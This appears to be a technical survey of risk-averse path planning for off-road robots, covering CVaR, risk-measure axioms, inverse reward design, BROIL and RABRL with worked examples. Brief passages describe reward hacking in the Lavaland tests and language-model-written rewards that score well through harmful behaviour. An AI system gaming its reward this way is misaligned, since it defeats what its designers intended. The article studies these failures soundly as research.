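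Very small values of α are hard to use because few samples fall in the tail. With 200 samples and α = 0.01, the average uses only two of them. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) tested values this small in simulation, including in a game of laser tag. In that game, the cost of the planner that optimises CVaR stayed near 20 at every α up to 0.5. A planner that minimised expected cost had a cost of 14.6 at α = 1 but 167.1 at α = 0.01. These costs are CVaR values, which favours the planner that optimises CVaR, but they suggest that the exact α can matter less than having some caution.

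### Which measures are sound?

Majumdar and Pavone propose six axioms for a risk measure ρ. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and asks each owner for a deposit, ρ(Z), to cover the robot's uncertain costs Z. A sensible agency would follow these rules:

| Axiom | Requirement | Meaning for a route |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) | A route that never costs more is never riskier |
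| Translation invariance | ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c | A certain extra cost of 10 adds 10 |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(βZ) = βρ(Z) for β ≥ 0 | Changing the unit of cost changes no decision |
| Subadditivity | ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | Two stretches together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks |
| Comonotone additivity | ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) if Z and Z′ rise and fall together | Two stretches that go wrong together do not offset each other |
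| Law invariance | Equal distributions have equal risk | Only the costs and their probabilities matter |

Expected cost, worst case and CVaR satisfy all six axioms, and every measure that does so is a weighted average of CVaRs at different values of α. The first four axioms define a coherent risk measure, a term from finance. Banking regulators made a similar choice in 2014, when the Basel Committee replaced VaR with CVaR in its market risk guidelines.

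Value at risk (VaR) is not subadditive, meaning that the VaR of a whole route can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. This matters when a robot checks each patch of ground separately. Suppose a route crosses two patches, and each independently has a 20% chance of trapping the robot. Each patch passes a 20% limit, but the chance of getting trapped somewhere on the route is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%.

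Mean plus variance, a popular measure in robotics, does worse. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller whose four equally likely costs are 1, 2, 3 and 4 with another whose costs are 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first never costs more than the second, but its mean plus variance is 3.75 against 3.44, so a robot using this measure picks the second. The robot's choice can also depend on the unit of cost. In the detour example, the short route scores 140 + 4,960 = 5,100 against the detour's 150, so the robot takes the detour. Dividing all costs by 1,000 changes the scores to 0.145 and 0.150, and the robot takes the short route. Majumdar and Pavone credit this measure with law invariance alone, but it also satisfies translation invariance, because adding a fixed cost raises the mean by that amount and leaves the variance unchanged.

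Using the standard deviation instead of the variance fixes the units problem, but monotonicity still fails. Suppose a third route has a cost of 150 under four models and 50 under the fifth. Its cost never exceeds the detour's. Its mean is 130 and its standard deviation is 40, so at κ = 1.645 it scores 196, and the planner rejects it because the low cost under the fifth model raises the standard deviation.

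The axioms assume that costs are measured in money, but learned rewards are not. Majumdar and Pavone also doubt that subadditivity and comonotone additivity apply to low-level control, where a robot cannot carry out the parts of a task separately. But both axioms have a clear meaning for choosing between routes, because the costs of a route's stretches add up.

### Mean plus standard deviation in practice

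*ProTrav* (Zuo, Prágr and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean plus κ standard deviations despite this flaw. It estimates the height of the ground from lidar points, and the estimate is uncertain where the lidar's view is blocked. At the edge of a ditch, the average of all plausible surfaces can be flat, so a planner that measures slope on the average surface would treat the ground as safe. *ProTrav* instead draws many complete surfaces that fit the lidar points, computes slope, roughness and step height on each, and converts them into a cost. The score at each location is calculated from the mean and standard deviation of these costs.

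In simulation, a wheeled robot made ten runs on each of two routes near a cliff whose edge was partly out of sight.

| Planner | Success on route 1 | Success on route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost from the average surface | 20% | 0% |
| *ProTrav*, κ = 0 | 80% | 0% |
| *ProTrav*, κ = 0.842 | 80% | 20% |
| *ProTrav*, κ = 1.645 | 90% | 90% |

On route 1, most of the gain came from averaging the costs of many surfaces instead of taking the cost of the average surface. This averaging did not help on route 2, where the robot fell in all ten runs at κ = 0 but only once at κ = 1.645. With ten runs per setting, success rates of 80% and 90% differ by a single run, but the jump from 0% to 90% is unlikely to be due to chance. On mountain terrain that the lidar covered well, the robot reached the goal in every run at every setting of κ, because there was little uncertainty to penalise.

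In one real-world trial, the robot started too close to a mound of loose soil, and the planner judged driving up the mound to be the best option. The supervisor stopped the robot because the soil gave little grip. No value of κ would fix this problem, because *ProTrav* models uncertainty about the shape of the ground, and the mound's shape was well known.

### Combining risk with length

A planner also has to decide how many extra metres a reduction in risk is worth. To keep risk separate from path length, we define it as the CVaR, at α = 0.4, of a route's cost in excess of 1 per metre. A third route in the example is 130 metres long and crosses only 10 metres of the unfamiliar ground.

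| Route | Length | Unfamiliar ground | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 m | 20 m | 100 |
| Middle | 130 m | 10 m | 50 |
| Detour | 150 m | 0 m | 0 |

Most planners minimize a weighted sum, length + λ × risk. At λ = 1, this sum equals the CVaR of the total cost, because CVaR is translation invariant, and the detour has the lower total, 150 against 200. The short route has the lower total when λ is below 0.5. *RCSP* similarly scores a path by its average progress towards the goal minus λ times the CVaR of its risk. *EGT* predicts many ways a robot might follow each candidate path over rough ground, then adds the CVaR of its tracking error and the CVaR of its lost progress to the remaining distance cost.

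No value of λ makes the weighted sum choose the middle route, because that route scores better than the short route only when λ is above 0.6 and better than the detour only when λ is below 0.4. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026) describes the same problem for robots that trade risk against information, where changing the weight in a linear sum can miss useful intermediate options.

Minimising length under a risk limit can find them. With a limit of 60, the short route is too risky and the middle route is the shortest that remains. But a limit can rule out every route, and the planner compares the routes that meet it only by length. If the limit were 100, the robot would take the short route even if a route one metre longer had no risk.

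A threshold penalty combines the two approaches by adding a penalty only when risk exceeds a set level. With a threshold of 60 and a fixed penalty of 40, the scores are 140 for the short route, 130 for the middle one and 150 for the detour. With a penalty of 20, the short route again has the lowest score, at 120. *DR2-MPPI* applies a penalty once the CVaR of hitting an obstacle passes a threshold, and it penalizes larger violations more heavily.

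*Learned Perceptive Forward Dynamics Model for Safe and Platform-aware Robotic Navigation* (Roth, Frey and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold penalty to plan paths for a legged robot. A network predicts where a sequence of commands will take the robot over the next five seconds and how likely the robot is to fail on the way, for instance by colliding. The planner rewards paths that end near the goal and penalises those whose predicted failure risk exceeds the threshold. It also counts the risk of neighbouring paths, so that failing to predict one collision does less harm.

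The team removed the risk penalty in simulation to measure its effect:

| Setting | Success | Mean path length | Mean path time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat obstacles, with penalty | 88.3% | 4.28 m | 9.23 s |
| Flat obstacles, without | 85.9% | 4.50 m | 7.73 s |
| Stairs and ramps, with penalty | 73.8% | 3.93 m | 8.68 s |
| Stairs and ramps, without | 69.2% | 3.96 m | 5.74 s |

With the risk penalty, the robot took 19% longer among flat obstacles and 51% longer on stairs and ramps, while path length barely changed. Success improved modestly, probably because the network also predicts that a robot stops where it fails. A path that ends in a collision therefore scores badly even without the penalty, because it ends far from the goal. Comparisons of planners need to include travel time as well as path length, since path length alone would not have shown the slowdown.

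Engineers can plot the Pareto front, the set of routes for which no other route is both shorter and less risky, instead of fixing one weight or limit in advance. All three routes in the example are on it. To compare planners, they can plot a curve for each by varying its caution setting. Cai, Everett and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Traversability Model for Risk-Aware Motion Planning in Off-Road Environments*, did this with success rate and travel time on simulated ground that was 70% vegetation. For some values of α, a CVaR planner gave a better trade-off than a planner with a hand-set penalty on vegetation, but the hand-set penalty reached the highest success rate. Comparing the planners at only one setting each could therefore have favored either method.

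### A constant added to every cell

Adding the same amount to the cost of every metre of ground can change which route a planner chooses, even though the differences between terrains stay the same. If an engineer adds 2 per metre, the short route's CVaR at α = 0.4 rises from 200 to 400 and the detour's from 150 to 450, so the cautious planner switches to the short route. If the engineer instead subtracts 0.5 per metre, the expected cost falls to 90 for the short route and 75 for the detour, so even a planner that ignores risk takes the detour.

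Adding a constant to the cost of every metre is the same as adding a weight on path length. If the demonstrations do not determine that constant, they do not determine how long a detour the planner should accept. Triest and colleagues (2023) trained on stretches of 75 time steps and added up one cell cost per step, so a constant adds the same amount to every path and leaves the fit unchanged. The constant also does not affect the planner's choice between paths with equal numbers of steps. It does affect the choice if a team passes the same cost map to a grid search, which compares routes with different numbers of cells.

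Averaging over several models can lead to a related error. Subtracting 140 from the cost that the fifth model gives every route doesn't change the order of the routes or the margins between them, so by the argument of the previous section the model fits the demonstrations just as well. The short route now costs 100, 100, 100, 120 or 140, and the detour costs 150 under four models and 10 under the fifth. At α = 0.4, CVaR is 130 for the short route and 150 for the detour, so the choice changes from the detour to the short route. The expected costs, 112 and 122, still differ by 10.

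Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, conclude that rewards need a common reference point before a robot can plan cautiously with several of them. They tried three:

- **The starting position.** Every model gives it the same reward, so a robot with very uncertain rewards tends to stay where it is.
- **Typical behaviour in training.** Every model gives the same reward to the average path from the training maps.
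- **The available alternatives.** Each model's rewards are measured against the total reward on offer across all paths.

Typical training behaviour worked best in their early tests, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

### Cell by cell or over the whole route

Many off-road planners calculate a CVaR for each cell and add up the results along the path. Triest and colleagues did this in 2023 with the costs from their 16 networks. This method produces an ordinary cost map, which any planner can search. The CVaR of a whole route can't be split into cell costs this way, so a planner that uses it has to evaluate complete routes.

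CVaR is subadditive, so the sum of the cell CVaRs is at least as large as the CVaR of the whole route. It is also comonotone additive, so the two are equal when the costs of all cells rise and fall together. This holds in the original example because each model assigns the same cost to each of the 20 unfamiliar metres. The CVaR of one unfamiliar metre at α = 0.4 is (10 + 2) / 2 = 6, which again gives a route total of 80 + 20 × 6 = 200.

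The results differ when the models assign high costs to different terrains. Suppose the 20 metres consist of five unfamiliar terrains, 4 metres of each. Each model assigns a cost per metre of 10 to one terrain, 2 to another and 1 to the remaining three, but the assignments vary so that every terrain receives the costs 1, 1, 1, 2 and 10 across the five models. The short route then costs 80 + 4 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 10) = 140 under every model. Adding up cell CVaRs still gives 200, so the planner takes a 150-metre detour that costs more than the short route under all five models.

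Random variation in the ground has a similar effect. If the penalty for each of the 20 metres were drawn independently, high and low values would largely cancel out, and the CVaR of the whole route would be about 155 instead of 200. Cell-by-cell CVaR is therefore better suited to uncertainty about the penalty for one kind of terrain than to random differences between patches of it.

Even so, the cell-by-cell method was substantially more robust than the whole-path method when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested them on a simulated grid with lava that was absent from training. The cell-by-cell method chooses the worst reward separately at each step, while the whole-path method chooses one worst reward for the entire path. They suspect the difference is due to the limited set of sampled rewards. The whole-path method needs a single sample that is pessimistic about every kind of ground at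 once, while the cell-by-cell method needs only one pessimistic sample for each kind.

The 2022 simulations by Cai and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their whole-route method simulated each candidate path on 1,024 sampled maps of traction and took the CVaR of the resulting costs. Their cell-by-cell method simulated each path once, using the average of the worst share α of traction values in every cell. At α = 0.2 the cell-by-cell method did as well or better, which the team attributes to the difficulty of estimating a small tail from samples. It could also replan more than 50 times a second, compared with 15 for the whole-route method. At higher α the whole-route method reached the goal faster, which fits the expectation that cell-by-cell caution is sometimes excessive.

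### How STEP plans with CVaR

*STEP*, which Fan and colleagues tested in an abandoned subway and a lava tube, puts these pieces together. It does not learn its costs from demonstrations. Each cell has several hazards, including collision, steps, tipping over and slipping, and *STEP* treats each hazard as an independent normal variable whose spread reflects sensor and position errors. Their weighted average R is also normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In the notation of this section, its CVaR is:

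CVaR_α(R) = μ + σ · φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)) / α

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of its cumulative distribution function. The factor after σ is 0.97 at α = 0.4 and 2.06 at α = 0.05. With normal costs, CVaR is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and *ProTrav*'s κ of 1.645 corresponds to an α of about 0.125. Assuming normal costs can understate rare disasters. For the short route in the example, the formula gives a CVaR of 239 at α = 0.2, while the true value is 280.

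For the route as a whole, *STEP* nests one CVaR inside another:

J = R₀ + CVaR(R₁ + CVaR(R₂ + … ))

Nesting CVaR is meant to keep a robot's decisions consistent over time. Suppose a robot accepts a route only if the CVaR of its cost, here the average of the worst two thirds of outcomes (α = 2/3), is at most 150. Beyond a bend, it will find one of two kinds of ground, with equal probability. On one, the route will cost 160, 140 or 140, each equally likely, and on the other it will cost exactly 150. Once past the bend, the robot will accept the route on either ground, because the CVaR is 150 in both cases. At the start, however, it faces six equally likely outcomes, three of which are 150. The worst four are 160, 150, 150 and 150, which average 152.5, so the robot rejects a route that it is certain to accept later. Nesting removes this contradiction by calculating the CVaR for each kind of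 ground first and then the CVaR of those two values, which is also 150. Majumdar and Pavone recommend nesting for this reason, but concede that the resulting number is harder to interpret.

With *STEP*'s independent normal costs, the nested formula reduces to the sum of the cell CVaRs. This sum is more cautious than the CVaR of the total cost. If the cells are equally uncertain, the sum's safety margin grows with the number of cells, while the margin for the total grows with the square root of that number. Over 20 such cells, the sum's margin is about 4.5 times as large.

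The long-range planner then looks for the path that minimises:

J + λ × path length, with CVaR(R_k) below a fixed limit in every cell k

The paper prints the length of each step as a squared term. The planner minimizes a weighted sum of risk and length, but it also limits risk, so it rejects a path through a cell that is too dangerous, however short the path is. Fan and colleagues keep λ, the weight on length, small so that risk dominates. In 50 simulated runs on random maps, the planner took short paths when its risk measure was close to the mean and made long detours at cautious settings.

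A strict risk limit can leave the robot with no path, for example when every narrow opening around it exceeds the limit. *STEP* lets its short-range planner exceed some limits, with a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. If the robot is trapped, the system also raises α step by step until it finds a way out.

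## Can a robot infer which terrain its reward does not cover?

Cautious planning needs several candidate rewards that assign different values to unfamiliar terrain. A team can train 16 networks on the same drives, but the networks may still assign similar values to terrain missing from the data. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a more direct method, inverse reward design. The robot treats its reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and relies on that evidence only where the training environment could test the reward.

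In their example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward does this well on maps of dirt and grass, but then the robot meets lava. The reward gives lava some value, but a reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour on all her maps, so the robot should consider both equally likely to be what she meant. The mud weight in a reward learned from driving is undetermined for the same reason.

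### The designer model

The method distinguishes the reward that the designer wrote, the proxy, from the true reward that she had in mind. Both are linear, with weights w̃ for the proxy and w* for the true reward. She is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour, as judged by the true reward, in the training environment:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average total of each feature along the routes a robot following the proxy would take in the training environment, so w*·φ̃ is the true reward of that behaviour. The number β measures how reliable the designer is. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, and at a very high β she almost always picks the best one.

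Bayes' rule turns this around to give a posterior over rewards:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability of a candidate reward w, and Z(w) is the sum of the exponential term over every proxy the designer could have written.

Suppose the training map has two routes, one with 10 metres of dirt and one with 6 metres of grass. The designer's proxy sends the robot along the dirt, and the only other proxy she could have written sends it over the grass. With β = 1 and two equally likely candidates for the true reward, the result is:

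| True reward per metre | Dirt route | Grass route | Chance of writing the dirt proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt −1, grass −2 | −10 | −12 | 88% | 98% |
| Dirt −1, grass −1 | −10 | −6 | 2% | 2% |

The dirt route has a true reward of −10 under both candidates, so the exponential term alone cannot distinguish them. Dividing by Z(w) does, because a designer who disliked grass no more than dirt would probably have written the other proxy. If the designer is less reliable (β = 0.1), the first candidate's posterior is only 58%.

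Neither route crosses lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero everywhere in the formula. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior. A lava weight of −10 remains as likely as a weight of 0, even if the designer's proxy sets the lava weight to 0. The width of the posterior thus shows which weights the training environment could test.

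### Two approximations

Z(w) is hard to compute because the robot must solve a planning problem for each proxy, and there can be infinitely many proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations.

The first draws a limited sample of proxies, plans with each, and adds up the results. The team found that including the candidate w itself among the proxies helped. Otherwise, if no sampled proxy produces the behaviour that suits w best, Z(w) is too small and w looks more probable than it is.

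The second shortcut adds up over routes instead of proxies:

Z(w) = (sum over routes of exp(w·φ(route)))^β

This gives the same posterior as maximum entropy IRL would after β demonstrations with average features φ̃, so trusting the designer more is equivalent to seeing more demonstrations. A robot can also learn such a posterior from real demonstrations, without any written reward.

Adding the same amount to every route's features leaves the posterior unchanged under either version of Z(w), so the posterior does not determine where zero lies.

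### Lavaland

The team tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid in which a robot moves one cell at a time towards a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, and neighbouring cells tended to have the same terrain. The four conditions covered two kinds of failure, side effects and reward hacking. A side effect is harm from something the designer left out. In reward hacking, the robot exploits features that no longer mean what they meant in training.

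| Condition | Input for each cell | What goes wrong with the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Visible lava, side effects | One feature per terrain, including lava | Training never tested the lava weight |
| Visible lava, reward hacking | Three features from each of two sensors, which agree in training | Lava looks like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| Latent lava, raw observations | 50 numbers, with a different distribution for each terrain | A linear fit to the known terrains gives lava an arbitrary score |
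| Latent lava, classifier | The class dirt, grass or target, computed from such numbers | The classifier has no class for lava |

The team drew the proxy reward at random in the two conditions with visible lava. The designer assigned rewards of 1 to a target, 0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass in the two conditions with latent lava. The team fitted the raw-observation proxy to 1,000 examples of the known terrains.

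Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report the share of runs that entered lava only in bar charts without printed numbers, so the results support a ranking of the methods better than exact rates. The charts' scales go up to 0.4 for visible lava and 0.8 for latent lava. With visible lava, inverse reward design with a cautious planner avoided lava far more reliably than a robot that followed the proxy reward literally. It did about as well with raw observations, even though no feature represented lava. All the methods did much worse with the classifier.

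Some runs would have avoided lava by luck. If lava covers 5% of cells at random, a path of 10 cells misses it 60% of the time, and a path is even more likely to miss lava that is clustered. The team measured only whether the robot entered lava, not how much longer the cautious routes were or how often the robot reached the target, so a robot that never left its starting cell would have had a perfect score.

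### Why the classifier made the problem harder

With raw observations, a linear reward has 50 weights, but the average scores of the three known terrains depend on only three combinations of those weights. Many rewards can therefore give the same average scores to dirt, grass and targets but different scores to lava, unless lava's average reading is a weighted sum of the average readings for the other three. In that case, their scores determine lava's score.

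There is a fair chance that the classifier labels at least one of a map's several lava cells "target", which gives a robot that follows the proxy reward literally a strong incentive to drive there.

Inverse reward design also performs worse when the proxy reward depends on a classifier's output, even if the method has access to the sensor data before classification. It still considers linear rewards on the raw sensor data, but the proxy's behaviour comes from planning on the classes, which are not a linear function of that data. The method must find a linear reward that roughly reproduces this behaviour while also estimating how uncertain that reward is. The first task is much easier when the proxy is itself linear in the raw data.

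### Planning for the worst sampled reward

A posterior does not make a robot cautious if the planner uses only its average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a set of rewards from the posterior and planned for the worst of them, in two ways:

Worst case per path: maximise min over w of w·φ(path)

Worst case per step: maximise the sum over steps of (min over w of w·φ(step))

The per-step version was more robust, probably because it needs only one pessimistic sample per terrain. For example, suppose a path crosses three unfamiliar terrains, and each sampled reward has an independent 10% chance of penalising any one of them heavily. With 100 samples, the chance that every terrain is heavily penalised by at least one sample is above 99.9%, so the per-step planner almost always penalises all three. The chance that at least one of the 100 samples heavily penalises all three terrains at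 once is only about 10%.

Like CVaR, the worst case depends on where zero lies. Suppose the first of two routes is better by 5 under reward A and worse by 1 under reward B:

| Zero point | First route under A, B | Second route under A, B | Better worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second route scores 0 | +5, −1 | 0, 0 | Second route |
| First route scores 0 | 0, 0 | −5, +1 | First route |

The differences between the routes are the same in both rows, but the chosen route is whichever one scores zero. A planner that maximises the average reward takes the first route in both rows.

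In the team's early tests, typical training behaviour worked best as the reference point. A path's score is then w·(φ(path) − φ̃), where φ̃ is the features of that behaviour. A path with the same features scores zero under every sampled reward, so disagreement between the samples cannot count against it. A path over lava has a feature that φ̃ lacks, and at least one sample is likely to penalise that feature heavily. This reference point would be less useful at a site with no dirt or grass, because no path there would resemble the training behaviour.

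When the robot instead compares each path with all the available paths, the subtraction leaves the logarithm of the path's probability under maximum entropy IRL. The robot therefore looks for a path that would be reasonably likely under every sampled reward.

The early tests used the same two kinds of visible-lava features as the main experiment, so the main results for visible lava come from a planner the team had already selected on similar problems. The latent conditions are a better test of whether that choice works on different problems.

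*Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) adapted this planner to a simulated robot arm carrying coffee. It replaced random samples of the weights with the best estimate and points one standard deviation to either side, which makes five candidates for two features. To simplify the search, the planner found the best path under each candidate, scored it under that same candidate, and followed the path with the lowest score. When the arm was confident about a laptop but unsure about a table, the cautious version avoided the table.

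### What the method takes for granted

The robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which the planner would avoid just as it avoids lava. A vehicle would likewise avoid a newly paved road that no training map included. The researchers expected that robots would need to ask the designer questions to tell good surprises from bad ones.

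How far the robot detours depends on the prior. Suppose the prior allows lava any penalty between 0 and 20 per metre, and dirt has a penalty of 1 per metre. The worst of 100 samples is then close to 20, so the per-step planner will take about 19 extra metres of dirt to avoid one metre of lava. If the prior goes up to 200, it will take almost 200. The training environment cannot correct this figure, because the posterior for lava equals the prior. Inverse reward design can therefore identify terrain that the reward does not cover, but it cannot determine how long a detour around that terrain is justified.

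*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) compared worst-case planning with a variance penalty in 12-by-12 grids, using simulated human answers to update the posterior. The best of four settings subtracted the variance, with a factor of 1, from the average reward. It lost less reward than the worst-case planners and had less uncertain outcomes. When the planner used the worst of 100 samples, or a variance penalty 100 times as large, the example routes stayed near the start. Liampas calls this "blindness to success", meaning that the robot values certainty so highly that it ignores its goal. However, a factor of 1 may not suit a robot whose rewards use another unit.

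The true reward, or something close to it, must also be among the candidates. Lavaland used only linear rewards. If a robot senses terrain only by its colour, a linear reward is unlikely to come close to the true one. For example, suppose black bog and white ice are dangerous but grey gravel is safe. A linear function of brightness must score grey between black and white, so it can never give gravel the best score. The robot may then be confident in its posterior even though no candidate is close to the true reward.

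The designer model also assumes that errors are independent and that the proxy leads to fairly good behaviour in training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the second assumption. It compares methods in which a language model writes rewards and revises them after seeing training results. A study with two people found that these rewards can lead to high benchmark scores through unnatural or even harmful behaviour. If such behaviour occurs in training, inverse reward design treats it as evidence of what the designer wanted.

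A designer can reduce the uncovered terrain by working with more environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment and combines them into one posterior, treating the proxies as independent given the true reward. But its planner uses the average reward, so terrain missing from every environment gets its average value under the prior, with no extra caution.

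### Balancing the average against the worst cases

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, replaced the worst case with an adjustable mixture. Their method, BROIL, starts from a posterior over rewards and chooses the behaviour that maximises:

λ × expected return + (1 − λ) × CVaR of the return

Return means total reward, and CVaR here averages the lowest returns, which are the lowest 5% at the paper's α of 0.95. The robot ignores risk at λ = 1 and considers only those lowest returns at λ = 0. The short route in the earlier example has an expected cost of 140 and a CVaR of 200, so its combined cost is 200 − 60λ. The robot prefers it to the 150-metre detour only when λ is above 0.83.

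Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on a small grid of white and red cells with 2,000 rewards sampled from a posterior. The one demonstration avoided red but did not include the top right of the grid, where the shortest way out crosses red cells. At λ = 1 the robot took this shortcut. At λ = 0 it avoided red completely when the method measured return relative to the demonstrator's, but crossed a red cell when the method measured absolute return. It crossed red in that case because some sampled rewards penalized white cells too, and a shorter path limited that penalty.

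Subtracting the demonstrator's return serves the same purpose as the training-behaviour reference point in Lavaland. BROIL differs mainly in averaging over a tail of the posterior, so a single extreme sample has less influence. BROIL also beat an older worst-case method that avoided red but often moved at random because it was designed to match the demonstrator's feature counts. But Brown and colleagues scored the methods on the same posterior that BROIL optimises, which favours BROIL.

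Computation time is also an obstacle for vehicles. BROIL took about two minutes on a laptop to plan for a grid of 3,600 cells, even with the posterior already available. The *TravSUITE* map has about 17 times as many cells and must be updated several times a second.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to continuous movement by training a policy with the same mixture of average and CVaR. In one simulation, a robot could cross ground with an average value of +5 but a 5% chance of −500. At high λ it drove straight across, and at low λ it took a longer path that avoided nearly all of that ground. Training became unstable near λ = 0, where only CVaR counts, and the policy for λ = 0.2 had both a better average and a better CVaR than the policy for λ = 0.

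They also tested a simulated arm that had learned from five comparisons between demonstrations that never entered one region. In the posterior, the weight for that region ranged from −1 to +1. In new layouts, the region sometimes lay between the arm and its target.

| Reward used for planning | Steps in the unfamiliar region | Steps at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely reward | 28.4 | 16.8 |
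| Average reward | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| Mixture with CVaR, λ = 0.15 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

These are averages per 200-step episode, over three training runs with 100 test episodes each. The most likely reward and the average reward both gave the region a positive weight, although the demonstrations contained no information about it. With the CVaR mixture, the arm mostly stayed out of the region. The last two rows differ slightly at the target, but results varied too much between episodes for that difference to mean much. Javed and colleagues found no sign that avoiding the region kept the arm from its goal.

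## What happens when a robot whose training had no mud meets mud?

Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, trained a simulated robot on demonstrations without mud and then sent it through a village with mud. They also recorded the length of every route, whereas the Lavaland tests of inverse reward design recorded only whether the robot entered lava.

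Risk averse Bayesian reward learning (RABRL) avoided mud completely in two of three test scenarios. In one of these, the detour made the route about 63% longer, and in the other, one version of the method found a mud-free route slightly shorter than the muddy one. According to the published numbers, the rule meant to make the robot cautious never took effect, which the paper does not discuss.

### From 64 candidate rewards to one

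RABRL uses a linear reward with one weight each for grass, mud and asphalt. Each weight can be −2, −1, 0 or 1, which gives 4³ = 64 candidate rewards. The method computes each candidate's posterior probability by multiplying its prior by its likelihood, then dividing by the sum of these products over all candidates. Inverse reward design is similar, but starts from a reward written by a designer instead of from demonstrations.

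For each demonstration, the likelihood of a candidate w includes the factor:

exp(β w·φ̄(w))

Here φ̄(w) is the average total of each feature along the routes that maximum entropy IRL predicts for a robot with weights w. The number β, between 0 and 1, represents confidence in the driver. The team set it to a fairly low 0.3.

The team tried two priors. The uniform prior gives equal probability to 60 of the candidates and zero to the four in which all three terrains have the same weight, because those four would fit any driving. The Dirichlet prior lets engineers state a preference between terrains in advance. It is a distribution over shares that add up to 1, so the method first converts each set of weights into shares. For example, weights of 0 for grass, −2 for mud and 1 for asphalt become shares of 26%, 3.5% and 70.5%. One parameter per terrain sets how strongly the prior favours a large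 share for that terrain. The paper does not list the team's parameters.

RABRL next measures how uncertain each terrain's weight is, using normalised entropy:

H = −(sum over the four values of p log₂ p) / log₂ 4

Here p is the posterior probability of each value. H is 0 when one value is certain and 1 when all four are equally probable. A threshold rule then picks the weight:

- If H ≥ 1 − ε, the terrain gets the lowest allowed weight, −2.
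- Otherwise it gets the average of its possible weights under the posterior.

A larger ε makes the robot more cautious. The team used ε = 0.01, so only a terrain with an entropy of at least 0.99 would get −2.

The result is a single reward, fixed before the robot sets out, so the planner needs only one cost map and engineers can inspect the weights in advance. Worst-case planning with inverse reward design has to evaluate many sampled rewards while the robot is operating.

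### The simulated village

The test used a 3D simulation of a village with buildings, trees and vehicles. The robot was a simulated Clearpath Warthog, a large all-terrain vehicle, with a lidar and two cameras. A person drove it by remote control in a part of the village without mud, staying almost entirely on asphalt to show a preference for roads over grass.

The team trained three models on the same demonstrations: RABRL with each of its two priors, and ordinary maximum entropy IRL as a baseline. Each model then drove the robot between the same start and goal five times in each of three scenarios, T1, T2 and T3, for 45 runs in total. Runs of the same model differed because the robot mapped its surroundings imperfectly.

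The baseline had already worked on a real robot. Wigness, Rogers and Navarro-Serment (2022), in *Robot navigation from human demonstration*, used it to teach a smaller Clearpath vehicle to drive along the edge of a road next to the grass. After six demonstrations at another site, its routes were closer on average to a human driver's than a standard planner's were for eight of nine pairs of waypoints. At the ninth, the terrains were familiar, but the road was narrower and had less grass beside it, and the robot left the road in one run.

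In the village, the three models learned these weights:

| Model | Grass | Mud | Asphalt | Entropy of grass | Entropy of mud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RABRL, uniform prior | −0.258 | −0.687 | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.981 |
| RABRL, Dirichlet prior | −0.687 | −1.253 | 1.000 | 0.759 | 0.797 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | −0.304 | 0.000 | 0.567 | – | – |

In the baseline, the gradient for mud was zero throughout training, so the weight for mud stayed at 0 and mud ranked above grass. Both versions of RABRL ranked mud last, and in both the entropy of asphalt was practically zero.

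That baseline weight depends partly on where it happened to start. In their own experiments, Wigness and colleagues started every weight at a random value between −5 and 5. If the mud weight had started that way here, it would have had a 47% chance of ending up below grass, which would have made the baseline avoid mud, and a 44% chance of ending up above asphalt, which would have made it steer toward mud.

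### What avoiding mud cost

Ellis and colleagues define risk as the share of the route that crosses mud. Multiplying that share by the average length gives the approximate distance in mud, which makes the scenarios easier to compare. The paper gives no unit for length.

| Scenario and model | Share in mud | Length | Change from baseline | Distance in mud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, maximum entropy IRL | 31.2% | 327.0 | – | 102 |
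| T1, RABRL uniform | 20.9% | 335.8 | +2.7% | 70 |
| T1, RABRL Dirichlet | 6.2% | 343.4 | +5.0% | 21 |
| T2, maximum entropy IRL | 17.2% | 267.2 | – | 46 |
| T2, RABRL uniform | 0% | 436.0 | +63.2% | 0 |
| T2, RABRL Dirichlet | 0% | 431.0 | +61.3% | 0 |
| T3, maximum entropy IRL | 89.9% | 465.0 | – | 418 |
| T3, RABRL uniform | 0% | 454.6 | −2.2% | 0 |
| T3, RABRL Dirichlet | 0% | 492.6 | +5.9% | 0 |

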